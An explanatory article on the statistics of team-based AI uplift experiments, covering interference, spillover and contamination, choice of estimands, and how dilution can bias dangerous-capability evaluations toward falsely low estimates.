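# Cluster randomization, spillover and interference in team-based AI uplift experiments

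## What a team-based uplift experiment measures, and the assumption behind it

An AI uplift experiment measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, relative to a stated alternative such as the internet alone. This change is called uplift, and it can be zero or negative. Researchers give some participants the system, withhold it from the others and compare the results. The participants under one condition form an arm, so the simplest design has an AI arm and a control arm. In a team-based experiment, the participants work in groups or come from the same laboratories and courses, and they can help and copy one another.

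Much of the interest in these experiments comes from the worry that AI could help people misuse biology or attack computer networks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what was then the largest public trial of this kind in synthetic biology. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to an AI arm, which had the internet and the leading large language models (the systems behind chatbots) of mid-2025, and 76 to a control arm, which had the internet alone. Four people in the AI arm (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6 percent) in the control arm. In the AI arm, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells in culture, against 55.3 percent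 in the control arm, though a gap at least that large in AI's favour would arise by chance about 6 times in 100 if AI made no difference. In a pooled analysis added after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large gain.

Participants in that trial worked alone. A trial of teams would more closely resemble a project that several people attempt together, but its results would be harder to interpret, partly because of the limits of randomization.

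### Why governments and AI companies want this evidence

Laws and company policies increasingly depend on evaluations of AI systems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, list the main ones: the EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations, and leading developers have committed to risk thresholds based on evaluation results. However, most of the available tests compare AI systems with each other. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for a model, cannot show whether a novice can get good advice from the model or has the manual skill to follow it. Hong and colleagues chose their models for strong scores on biology benchmarks, but the models still often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and participants in both arms rated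 YouTube their most helpful resource.

Studies differ in what they mean by uplift, so anyone comparing them should check each definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents the variation. RAND, a US research institute, counts any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute applies the term to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, without comparing human performance.

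Randomization makes the comparison between arms fair. If a survey found that biologists who use AI finish more experiments, the most motivated or skilled biologists may have taken up AI first, and the survey data could not separate that from a real effect. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, including things that nobody thought to measure, so a difference beyond chance must come from something that happened after assignment. Randomization does not stop participants from affecting one another once the experiment starts.

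### What a difference between arms means when people affect each other

Statisticians define a causal effect through potential outcomes, the results that one person would get under each possible assignment. If Ana would score 60 points on a planning task with AI and 40 without it, the effect of AI on her score is 20 points. Nobody can observe both scores, because Ana takes the task only once, but with many participants the average score in each arm estimates the average that all participants would have scored under that condition. Daniel Sussman and Edoardo Airoldi note in *Elements of estimation theory for causal effects* (2017) that *n* people have 2*n* potential outcomes in this simple case, and an experiment shows *n* of them.

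Now let Ana work with Ben, who passes on useful answers. Ana's score depends on Ben's access as well as Ana's own, which makes four potential outcomes:

| Ana has AI | Ben has AI | Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 |
| Yes | No | 60 |
| No | Yes | 55 |
| Yes | Yes | 65 |

If six people can all affect one another, each has 2⁶ = 64 potential outcomes, one for each possible assignment of the group, instead of two. That makes 384 for the whole group, and researchers observe only six of them. Each person has fewer potential outcomes if people affect only their own teammates, a restriction that statisticians call partial interference. Six people in two teams of three then have 2³ = 8 potential outcomes each.

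A plain difference between the arm averages now depends on how the researchers assign access, even when the people and the AI system are the same and the randomization is sound. Suppose there are many pairs, all with the scores in the table. If the researchers give AI to exactly one randomly chosen member of each pair, every AI user scores 60 and every control participant 55, a difference of 5 points. If they toss a separate coin for each person, half of the participants in each arm have a partner with AI, so AI users average 62.5 and control participants 47.5, a difference of 15. If they toss one coin for each pair, the averages are 65 and 40, a difference of 25.

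Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, conclude that "the" average effect of a treatment has no definite meaning in such a setting. They propose a substitute based on how much each person's result would change if that person's access changed and everyone else's assignment stayed fixed. They average this effect over the participants, and then over all the assignments the design could have produced. In the example, the result is 15 points under any of the three designs, because a partner always has an even chance of having AI, but comparing the arm averages recovers it only under the design with separate coin tosses. Sävje and colleagues distinguish this quantity from the contrast between treating everybody and treating nobody, which is 25 points here and is also a legitimate thing to want to know.

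The ordinary comparison can even get the sign of an effect wrong. VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran (2014), in *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis*, recount Michael Sobel's 2006 study of Moving to Opportunity, a US government experiment that offered relocation help to randomly chosen families in poor neighbourhoods of five cities. Many participants probably knew each other, and a family that moved away could leave those who stayed with less support. Sobel showed that the ordinary comparison yields the effect of the offer on the families who received it, minus the effect of neighbours' departures on the families who didn't. If the offer lowers its recipients' well-being by 2 points on some scale and the departures lower the other families' by 5, the comparison shows a gain of 3 points although everyone is worse off.

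### The no-interference assumption

All three designs in the example would give the same answer if Ben's access made no difference to Ana's score. This is the no-interference assumption, under which each participant's outcome depends only on that participant's own assignment. VanderWeele and colleagues trace the definition to page 19 of a 1958 work by the statistician David Cox. Interference was familiar from farm trials, where a treatment on one plot can reach the next and a fallow row between plots sometimes prevents this. VanderWeele and colleagues point out that interference between people comes mainly from social interaction, and that often no design can remove it.

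The common version of the no-interference assumption comes from Donald Rubin, who in 1980 made it part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) splits SUTVA into two parts. One is no interference, and the other rules out hidden versions of the treatment, such as a model that its provider updates midway through a study.

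Researchers disagree about how much damage a violation does. Sävje and colleagues quote a 2015 textbook by Guido Imbens and Rubin as saying that "causal inference is generally impossible without no-interference assumptions", and reply that this view severely exaggerates the problem. They prove that when the amount of interference is limited, the standard estimates from a large enough sample come close to their substitute average, even if the pattern of interference is unknown. Researchers who wrongly assumed no interference may therefore still have estimated something meaningful.

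This result is only modestly reassuring for uplift studies with teams. It concerns large samples, and the studies that Paskov and colleagues examined had a median of 110 participants. Sävje and colleagues also show that the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow, because the standard formulas miss the extra uncertainty that interference creates. Their proof requires that the links the design creates between people's assignments do not match too closely the links through which people affect each other. Giving AI to exactly one member of every pair breaks that condition completely, which is why the example produced 5 points under that design instead of 15. The theorem also does not guarantee an estimate of the 25-point contrast, which is the relevant one for a reviewer who wants to know what a whole team can do with AI.

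### Interference and similarity are different problems

Team studies have another difficulty, easily confused with interference, which is that people who work or learn together tend to get similar results. A good instructor improves results across a whole course, and a badly equipped laboratory holds back everyone in it. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and the intraclass correlation measures how strongly its members' results resemble each other. If researchers assign whole courses to one arm or the other, thirty students from one course provide less information than thirty unrelated students would, because their results partly reflect the same course. The estimate is still right on average, but it would vary more if the researchers repeated the experiment.

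Interference changes which effect a study estimates. In the example, a study that gives AI to one member of each pair will find a difference near 5 points, whether it recruits fifty pairs or fifty thousand. If the researchers wanted the effect of giving AI to both members, this estimate is about 20 points too low, and recruiting more pairs would make them more confident in it without correcting the error.

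Either problem can occur without the other. Students from one course who take a test in separate booths will have similar scores because the same person taught them, but one student's AI access cannot affect another's score. If two strangers share a laboratory machine and AI gets one of them to it sooner, the other has to wait, so each one's result depends on the other's access. Their scores need not be similar, and may differ more than those of two people picked at random. Adding clusters would fix the imprecision in the first case, but the second requires a different design, or at least a clear statement of which effect the researchers want to measure.

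### Spillover and contamination

Paskov and colleagues give the best available account of how people who run uplift studies see the threat. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 16 of the 53 practitioners they had approached, whom they found through published studies and referrals. Each had run, or was running, at least one uplift study of language models. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which 15 were randomized trials, six dealt mainly with biology, and seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse. Three of the studies were not expected to be published, because of proprietary or security concerns, so the interviews include work that is missing from the open literature. The sample leans heavily towards the United States, and only one interviewee came from an AI company.

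Paskov and colleagues draw on these conversations to distinguish two ways AI's influence can spread within a study. Spillover occurs when AI influences a person through other participants, by way of conversation, shared strategies or joint work, as when a control participant copies a protocol that a teammate drafted with AI. Contamination occurs when control participants break the rules by using AI themselves, for example by opening a chatbot on a phone. Some clinical researchers use "contamination" for both, which makes older trial reports easy to misread.

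Contamination and spillover need different precautions, as the trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates. They blocked language models in the control arm on the study laptops and the network to prevent contamination. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Having people work independently limits spillover. Blocking email and messaging also limits it, and Hong and colleagues did this to prevent outside help. Neither the website filter nor the survey question about AI use would have detected a control participant who learned a technique by watching someone from the AI arm.

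Paskov and colleagues graded each threat by how specific it is to language models. They gave spillover and contamination the same middle grade, meaning that earlier trials offer precedents but the standard remedies are inadequate. Two of them graded independently, a third settled disagreements, and they describe the result as a structured judgment. The argument for this grade is stronger for contamination than for spillover. A control participant with an internet connection can often find a chatbot. One interviewee contrasted uplift studies with drug trials, where a control patient who wants the drug probably can't get it. On spillover, the interviewees pointed to classrooms, laboratories, workplaces and training programmes, where people routinely exchange information. Researchers had to deal with that long before language models existed, and their methods may carry over to AI studies better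 than the shared grade implies.

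## Deciding which effect to estimate: one person with AI, or a team with AI

Researchers planning a team experiment need to choose their estimand, the exact quantity the study will estimate, before they decide who gets AI. "The effect of AI" could mean the gain to a member who gets access, to that member's teammates, or to a team in which everyone has access. These gains can differ widely, and usually only one is relevant to a given threat model, meaning an account of who might cause harm and how.

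### Matching the effect to the threat

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla form a team. Let Y(1,0,0) be the result when only Ana has AI, Y(1,1,1) the result when all three have it, and Y(0,0,0) the result when nobody does. Y may be a joint result, such as whether the team finishes a protocol, or one member's own score. A person who works alone has only Y(1) and Y(0). Different threat models then call for different contrasts:

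| Threat model | Contrast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A lone novice | Y(1) − Y(0) | Someone with no collaborators asks a chatbot for help |
| A small group in which everyone has AI | Y(1,1,1) − Y(0,0,0) | All members use a widely available model |
| A group with one AI user | Y(1,0,0) − Y(0,0,0) | Only one member knows how to get past a model's refusals |
| One person doing a group's work | Y(1) − Y(0,0,0) | AI stands in for collaborators whom the person could not recruit |

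The trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices worked independently, estimates only the contrast for a lone novice. Comparing one person who has AI with a team that lacks it changes both the number of people and their access to AI, so the result is not the effect of AI on any fixed set of people. Reviewers still need this comparison if the concern is that one person could now do what used to take several.

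If only Ana has AI and the researchers score each member separately, Y(1,0,0) − Y(0,0,0) for Ana's score measures the effect of having AI when no teammate does. The same difference for Ben's score measures only spillover, because Ben has no AI in either case.

The contrast is only part of an estimand. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, also ask researchers to specify the population, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference in means or an odds ratio) and how they will handle disruptions such as a participant who stops the treatment. For uplift studies, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that the definition of the population should distinguish novices from experts, and people who know AI tools well from those who don't. In a team study, the mix of members also matters, because three novices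 may gain more or less from AI than two novices and a trained biologist.

### Direct, spillover, total and overall effects

Epidemiologists needed names for these effects because a vaccine can protect people who never receive it. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran gave them formal definitions in 2008. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, explains most of them by comparing a population in which some people have had a vaccine with another in which nobody has. Teams can take the place of populations. Suppose the three members of a team are interchangeable and score as follows:

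| Members with AI | Score of a member with AI | Score of a member without AI | Average over the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 40 |
| One of three | 60 | 51 | 54 |
| All three | 66 | – | 66 |

The treated share, α, is the fraction of a team's members who have AI. In teams with that share, Ȳ(1;α) is the average score of members with AI, Ȳ(0;α) is the average score of members without it, and Ȳ(α) is the average score of all members. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* sets out the Hudgens and Halloran effects in this notation. The versions below reverse the order of subtraction because vaccine researchers count infections, where lower is better, while higher scores are better here. The examples compare three-person teams with one AI user (α′ = 1/3) to those with none (α = 0).

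| Effect | What it compares | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Members with and without AI, at the same treated share | DE(α′) = Ȳ(1;α′) − Ȳ(0;α′) | 60 − 51 = 9 |
| Spillover (also "indirect") | Members without AI, at two treated shares | IE(α,α′) = Ȳ(0;α′) − Ȳ(0;α) | 51 − 40 = 11 |
| Total | Members with AI at one share, members without it at the other | TE(α,α′) = Ȳ(1;α′) − Ȳ(0;α) | 60 − 40 = 20 |
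| Overall | All members, at two treated shares | OE(α,α′) = Ȳ(α′) − Ȳ(α) | 54 − 40 = 14 |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects, here 9 + 11 = 20. If Ben and Carla get AI too, Ana's score rises by another 6 points, from 60 to 66. This is also spillover, but on someone who already has AI. It brings the gain from equipping the whole team to 26 points.

The "direct effect" is how much more the user gains than their teammates, not the full benefit that AI gives the user, so the name can mislead. In this example, the user gains 20 points but the direct effect is only 9, because the teammates gain too. If Ana passed on everything useful straight away, the direct effect would be zero however much the AI had helped. A researcher who gives AI to one member of every team and compares users with non-users would then report no uplift, and a reviewer might wrongly conclude that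 the system is harmless.

Teams that hand in one joint product, such as a single written plan, have no separate scores for their members, so researchers can estimate only the overall effect. This is the relevant effect for a threat model about what a group can achieve. To estimate all four effects, researchers need individual scores and teams that differ in the share of members with AI access. This variation usually comes from a two-stage design, which assigns a share to each team and then picks the members who get access.

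### Why individual uplift does not settle team uplift

Measuring uplift on people working alone is simpler and cheaper than measuring it on teams, but inferring the team effect from it can give the wrong answer, even if teammates never influence one another. Suppose that each of three people has a 50 percent chance of completing a laboratory step, that AI raises this to 70 percent, and that their successes are independent. Individual uplift is 20 percentage points. If a project consists of three such steps, each done by a different person, and all three must work, giving everyone AI raises the chance of success from 12.5 to 34.3 percent, a gain of about 22 points. If instead all three people attempt the same step and one success is enough, the chance rises from 87.5 to 97.3 percent, a gain of about 10 points. If only one of the three has AI, the gain is 5 points in both cases.

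Interaction between teammates adds to the difficulty. AI may supply knowledge that a lone worker lacks and a mixed team already has. A chemist working alone might gain a great deal from a model's advice on cell culture, and much less with a cell biologist at the next bench. But AI could also help teams more than individuals by improving coordination, for instance by translating between specialists or keeping track of who is doing what. It could also make coordination worse. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier laboratory study in which trust and coordination suffered, so overall team performance fell even though the AI was better than humans at the task. Which effect dominates is an empirical question, and a few experiments have varied both the team and the AI.

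### Experiments that vary both the team and the AI

All of these experiments measure productivity in office work, with models from 2024 or earlier. They show how much the estimated effect of AI can depend on which groups are compared, but not how much AI would help a team with a biological or cyber task.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of individuals with teams, at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Their analysis covers 791 professionals, who spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. They randomized separately within eight groups, defined by four business units and two regions. Each pair randomly matched someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side, and either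 both members had AI or neither did. People with AI also had an hour of training in how to use it, so the experiment estimates the combined effect of access and training.

Expert raters who did not know the conditions scored each solution, and the researchers analysed each pair as one unit. The table gives average quality in standard deviations above people who worked alone without AI:

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
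|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In a pair | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

AI therefore seems to have helped pairs less than half as much as it helped individuals. However, the gain for pairs could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.24), and so could the gap between the two gains. The gap is 0.23 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.17 calculated from the published standard errors. The same calculation gives a 95 percent interval for the gain in pairs of about −0.10 to 0.40, which includes the estimate for individuals. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that roughly 60 percent of the gain for individuals came from AI doing what a teammate would otherwise do, and 40 percent from help that pairs could also use. They call this split indicative, and the interval for pairs is wide enough that the true split could be very different.

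More detailed results fit the idea that AI replaces a missing specialist. Without AI, research staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones. This difference disappeared with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also split the sample by whether developing new products was part of people's core job. In the experienced group, AI raised quality by 0.43 standard deviations for individuals but only about 0.09 for pairs. In the less experienced group, the gains were 0.32 for individuals and 0.31 for pairs. This pattern is consistent with AI adding little to a team that already has the expertise and a lot to one that lacks it, but it is only weak evidence because the figure for less experienced pairs has a standard error of about 0.27. If it holds, it is important for misuse studies, because a small gain in a team of specialists would not rule out a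 large one in a team of novices.

Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, come closest to comparing teams with one AI user to teams in which everyone has AI. They randomly formed 122 teams of three to five people from 435 participants, and randomly gave each team no AI, one shared ChatGPT access point, or one for every member. Each team wrote a series of articles and a business strategy. On a ten-point scale, average quality was 5.59 without AI, 5.99 with one access point and 5.97 with one for each member. The extra access points did not raise average quality, and the estimated range for their effect, from −0.30 to 0.17 points, makes a large benefit unlikely. But the whole team could use the single access point, so the experiment did not test how a team would do if only one member could consult the AI and the others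 had to rely on what that person passed on.

Results are less consistent when researchers compare one person who has AI with a human team. At Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI scored slightly above pairs without it. In Li and colleagues' study, 139 people working alone with ChatGPT did worse than the teams without AI. They also spent less time on the tasks, and those who spent about as much time as the teams performed about as well as the teams without AI. The people working alone were tested in a separate experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to work alone or in a team, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

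*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which AI raised output per person but lowered output per team. Ju and Aral randomly assigned each of 2,234 online participants, on arrival, to a human partner or to an AI agent built on GPT-4o, and gave them 40 minutes to produce advertisements. People paired with the agent submitted about 5.8 advertisements each, 50 percent more than the 3.9 from people with a human partner. But a pair of humans submitted 7.6 between them, so teams with an AI member produced 24 percent fewer. Output per worker would matter to an employer with a fixed payroll, while an analyst comparing a lone actor who has AI with a two-person cell would need output per team.

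Neither figure measures the uplift from having AI access compared with having none. As Ju and Aral acknowledge, nobody in the experiment worked alone without the agent, so part of the 50 percent may come from not having a human partner. Two humans had to agree before they could submit an advertisement, which could make them slower than one person with the agent even if the agent contributed nothing. Participants with a human partner could also generate images with an AI tool, so they were not a control arm without AI. Ju and Aral also dropped 83 human pairs in which one partner did not finish, so their result applies to pairs that stay together. A planner whose threat model includes people leaving the group would need a different rule for such cases.

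Average quality may be the wrong outcome for misuse, where one exceptionally successful group could matter more than many mediocre ones. At Procter & Gamble, 5.8 percent of solutions by individuals without AI ranked in the top tenth of all submissions. The proportion was 1.9 percentage points higher for individuals with AI, 3.7 points higher for pairs without AI and 9.2 points higher for pairs with AI, although the difference between the two kinds of pair could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Li and colleagues found that teams with one AI access point per member were more likely than teams with only one to do very well or very badly, though their average results were almost equal. Researchers who care about rare successes should choose an outcome that measures them, such as the share of teams that complete the whole task.

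### Averaging over teams or over people

Even after researchers have chosen a contrast, they have to decide how to average it. Suppose a study has equally many teams of two and teams of six, and that AI raises scores by 30 points in the small teams and 10 in the large ones. The average over teams is (30 + 10)/2 = 20 points. The average over people is (2 × 30 + 6 × 10)/8 = 15 points, because three quarters of the participants are in large teams. In general, if team *j* has *n*ⱼ members and an effect of *D*ⱼ, and there are *M* teams, the two quantities are:

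- team-average effect = (*D*₁ + … + *D*ₘ) / *M*
- person-average effect = (*n*₁*D*₁ + … + *n*ₘ*D*ₘ) / (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₘ)

Kahan and colleagues use the terms cluster-average and participant-average, and show how much the two can differ. In their fictional trial, the true effect is 5 in three clusters of 10 people and 1 in three clusters of 100, so the cluster average is 3 and the participant average is about 1.4. For a difference in means or in success rates, the two averages can differ only if the treatment effect varies with cluster size. For an odds ratio, they can also differ when the effect is the same in every cluster and only the underlying success rate varies with size.

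In uplift studies, the effect of AI plausibly depends on team size. Larger teams are more likely to include someone who already has a skill the others lack, and they have more coordinating to do. If each team represents one attempt at a harmful project, the team average is the natural choice, because a project by two people counts as much as a project by six. The person average suits a question about how much AI helps the typical worker or student. If the threat model specifies a group of two, the relevant figure is the effect for teams of two, which is 30 points in the example, rather than either average. Researchers can avoid the choice by making all teams the same size, but then they learn nothing about other sizes.

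Researchers also need to decide which average effect to estimate before choosing a statistical model, since different models weight teams differently. Kahan and colleagues warn that mixed-effects models, a standard tool for clustered data, weight each cluster by both its size and how similar its members' results are. When the effect varies with cluster size, such a model generally estimates neither the average effect across people nor the average across teams, and recruiting more teams does not remove the error.

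## How AI help passes between participants, and which way it biases the result

When one member of a team has AI, the others may copy that person's work, pick up ideas from conversation or lose their turn on shared equipment. Uplift looks too small if these effects help control participants and too large if they hold them back. A designer who knows which effects are likely in a given laboratory or course can often predict the direction of the error before collecting any data.

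### What passes, to whom, and what trace it leaves

| Route | What passes | To whom | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI output | An answer or plan that the AI wrote | Anyone to whom a user sends or shows it | Messages, and text that matches the AI system's logs |
| Copied protocol or code | A working file that a user made with AI | Teammates, and anyone who opens the shared folder | File history, and identical steps or mistakes |
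| Prompting methods | Ways to phrase requests and check answers | Other people with AI | Similar prompts in several users' logs |
| Overheard talk | Hints, and terms to search for | Anyone within earshot | Usually none, or a sudden change in web searches |
| Observed technique | A way of handling equipment | Anyone who can see the bench | Video or an observer's notes |
| Shared benches and queues | Delays and shortages | Everyone who uses the same equipment | Booking records and stock counts |
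| Rivalry or discouragement | Only the knowledge of who has AI | Participants who learn their arm | Changes in effort or dropout |

Researchers can search files and messages for text that the AI produced, but help passed on in conversation leaves no such record. A study that counts only recorded sharing will therefore tend to underestimate how much help passed between people.

Control participants can also receive AI output from other people, without opening a chatbot or noticing that the help came from AI. In interviews for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), students reported that classmates they asked for help often passed on AI output or told them to ask the AI.

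Prompting methods spread in much the same way. Office workers in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), another interview study, commonly learned about AI through casual conversation, and one said that a group learns a tool's weaknesses faster than an individual does. These tips are of little use to control participants who follow the rules, because they have no AI to prompt. The tips improve results in the AI arm, which raises the uplift estimate.

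Experiments suggest that AI can influence a team through ordinary conversation, even when nobody is trying to teach anything. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026), participants answered customer complaints with ChatGPT, which the researchers had set to write either empathically or formally. The researchers then analysed how each participant spoke in a face-to-face interview with another person. Across this and a second randomized experiment, exposure to AI affected the language people shared, what they paid attention to and how they understood their work. These findings don't show that a listener would do better at a laboratory task.

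Competition for equipment usually hurts control participants, for example when AI users book the only incubator first. But AI use can also help control participants, because people who ask an AI their questions leave the instructor more time for everyone else.

Knowing who has AI can change people's effort even if no help passes between them. Control participants may work harder to prove that they can manage without it, which makes uplift look smaller, or they may give up, which makes it look larger. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Best Intentions*, found evidence of discouragement in 130 rural Chinese boarding schools. When some pupils received extra workbooks, other pupils' performance fell, especially if they had close ties to the recipients. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to pupils losing confidence when they saw classmates receive the workbooks.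 Adults in a paid experiment may care less than schoolchildren, but they could react the same way when a teammate logs in to a powerful model.

AI access may also change how much people interact. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, an INSEAD working paper, bases the claim in its title on a field experiment. Its proposed explanation is that AI frees up time for collaboration and makes its users more valuable as sources of knowledge. The students in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* described less interaction, with students turning to AI instead of classmates, and the loss of peer support also affected those who did not use AI. In a mixed team, more contact would spread AI help to control participants, whereas less contact would deprive them of help they would have had if nobody had AI.

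### How the estimate moves

Suppose that 20 percent of participants complete a task without AI and 40 percent complete it with AI when nobody affects anybody else. The uplift for a lone user is then 20 percentage points. The table shows what a study would find on average if participants did affect one another:

| What happens | AI arm | Control arm | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
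| Control participants obtain half the benefit through peers | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| AI users take scarce equipment | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| AI users teach one another | 45% | 20% | 25 points |
| AI users teach one another, and control participants obtain a quarter of the original benefit | 45% | 25% | 20 points |

Two of these situations produce the same estimate of 25 points for different reasons. When AI users take scarce equipment, they gain no more than a lone user would, and the extra 5 points come from harm to the control arm. When AI users teach one another, the full 25 points is a real gain, but only for people using AI in a group, since someone working alone would gain 20. In the last row, the estimate happens to be right for a lone user even though participants in both arms affected results in their own arm or the other, so a plausible estimate is not evidence that there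 was no spillover.

The leak to control participants follows a simple rule. Let *p* be the success rate without AI, Δ the uplift without spillover, and *s* the fraction of that uplift that leaks to the control arm. The AI arm then averages *p* + Δ and the control arm *p* + *s*Δ, so the study estimates

(*p* + Δ) − (*p* + *s*Δ) = (1 − *s*)Δ.

With *s* = 0.5, an uplift of 20 points is estimated as 10. Statisticians call this dilution. The same formula covers harm to control participants, which makes *s* negative. In the equipment example, *s* is −0.25, so the estimate is 1.25 × 20 = 25 points. In the three-person team of the previous section, where the user gained 20 points and each teammate gained 11, *s* is 11/20 = 0.55.

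If AI users also help one another, and this adds a fraction *r* of the original uplift to their results, the estimate becomes (1 + *r* − *s*)Δ. In the last row of the table, *r* = *s* = 0.25, so the two errors cancel.

The value of *s* depends on the study as well as on the AI system. It will usually rise with the treated share, because a control participant with five AI-using colleagues has more chances to receive AI help indirectly than a participant with one. It will probably also rise with time. Paskov and colleagues describe a resulting trade-off, in which longer studies in realistic settings carry more risk of spillover, while short, tightly controlled studies limit that risk but look less like real AI use.

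Researchers who knew *s* could recover Δ by dividing the estimate by 1 − *s*, provided AI users did not affect one another. The same division would widen the confidence interval, doubling its width when *s* is 0.5, and uncertainty about *s* would widen it further.

### A spillover that hid an effect: deworming in Kenya

The classic example of dilution comes from public health. Treating a child for intestinal worms also protects other children, because fewer people can pass on the infection. In a 2001 working paper, Miguel and Kremer noted that earlier experiments had randomized individual pupils within schools and found small, statistically insignificant effects on education. If untreated classmates also benefited, those experiments compared treated children with partly protected ones.

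In *Worms*, Miguel and Kremer (2004) studied a Kenyan project that phased deworming treatment into whole schools in random order, which let them compare schools instead of classmates. They found that absenteeism fell by a quarter in the treated schools, and that health and attendance also improved among untreated children there and in neighbouring schools. Test scores did not improve. They argue that randomizing individuals can underestimate the benefits in two ways, because it misses the comparison group's gains and makes the treated group's gains look smaller. A team study that compares AI users with their own teammates can underestimate the benefits of AI in the same two ways. The gains in neighbouring schools also show that help can spread beyond a cluster even when researchers treat whole clusters.

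These findings were disputed for years. Aiken and colleagues published a replication in 2014, and Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2014) wrote a formal reply, *Estimating deworming school participation impacts and externalities in Kenya*. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, in which the original researchers also defend their study, acknowledges that the reanalysis corrected various errors but maintains that all three main findings survived: fewer infections and better attendance among both treated and nearby untreated children, and no gain in test scores.

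The wider evidence on mass deworming is mixed. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes reviews of pooled trials, by Cochrane and the Campbell Collaboration, that found no average effect on nutrition or education. Another review found a significant gain in weight, though its estimate of 0.13 kg was close to Cochrane's 0.11 kg. Researchers broadly agree that trials which treated only children with confirmed infections found large benefits. The arithmetic of dilution applies to uplift studies whichever side is right, but the dispute weakens the Kenyan study as evidence of how large a real spillover can be.

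### Why a falsely low estimate is the dangerous one

Medical researchers often tolerate a bias toward zero because they usually want to show that a drug works, and a positive result is more convincing when dilution has made it harder to get. In a test for dangerous capabilities, dilution makes it easier to reach the reassuring conclusion that AI makes little difference.

Suppose a developer decides in advance that an uplift of 15 points or more would call for stronger safeguards. If the true uplift is 20 points and *s* is 0.5, the study will estimate about 10 points, and the developer will probably conclude that the model doesn't need them. A larger sample would not correct this bias. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern.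 In a team study, a threshold for ruling out a capability means little unless the developer also states how much spillover the design allowed.

Dilution also makes a study more likely to miss a real effect. With about 80 independent participants in each arm, a study has roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. If spillover lifts the control arm to 30 percent, that chance falls to about 26 percent, and restoring it to 80 percent would take about 350 people per arm. A reader who sees only "no significant difference" cannot tell whether the model is harmless or spillover diluted the comparison.

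The bias is instead upward when control participants lose equipment, confidence or help from colleagues. It is also upward when AI users teach one another but the threat model concerns a person acting alone. A developer may then withhold a useful model or add unnecessary safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluations to prevent both excessive and insufficient caution, but excessive caution is easier to correct because a developer can release a delayed model later but usually cannot take back one whose weights it has published.

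For claims about benefits, the dangerous error is instead to overestimate the AI's effect. If a company reports that its model helps security teams defend networks, but the control teams did badly because the AI teams monopolised the test servers, customers may rely on protection they do not have.

A reviewer can sometimes use the direction of the bias without knowing its size. If the only plausible spillover is AI help reaching control participants, the expected estimate is a lower bound on the uplift for a lone user. Evidence of a large uplift is then still valid, but a small estimate doesn't show that the uplift is small. This reasoning fails if competition for equipment, discouragement or teaching among AI users is also plausible.

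### Measured peer effects of AI access

Recent workplace and classroom studies provide more evidence on how AI use spreads than on how it changes other people's results. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed software engineers at Microsoft during the early-2026 introduction of Copilot CLI, a coding agent. An engineer's odds of trying the tool were 216 percent higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks than if none had. At that ratio, a 5 percent chance of starting in a given week would become about 14 percent. Odds were 82 percent higher if the engineer's direct manager used the tool.

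Nobody randomized the colleagues' use, however. Murphy-Hill et al. adjusted for the week, the division and each engineer's earlier activity, but engineers in the same part of a company may start using a tool together because it suits their current project. Some of the association may therefore not be due to peer influence.

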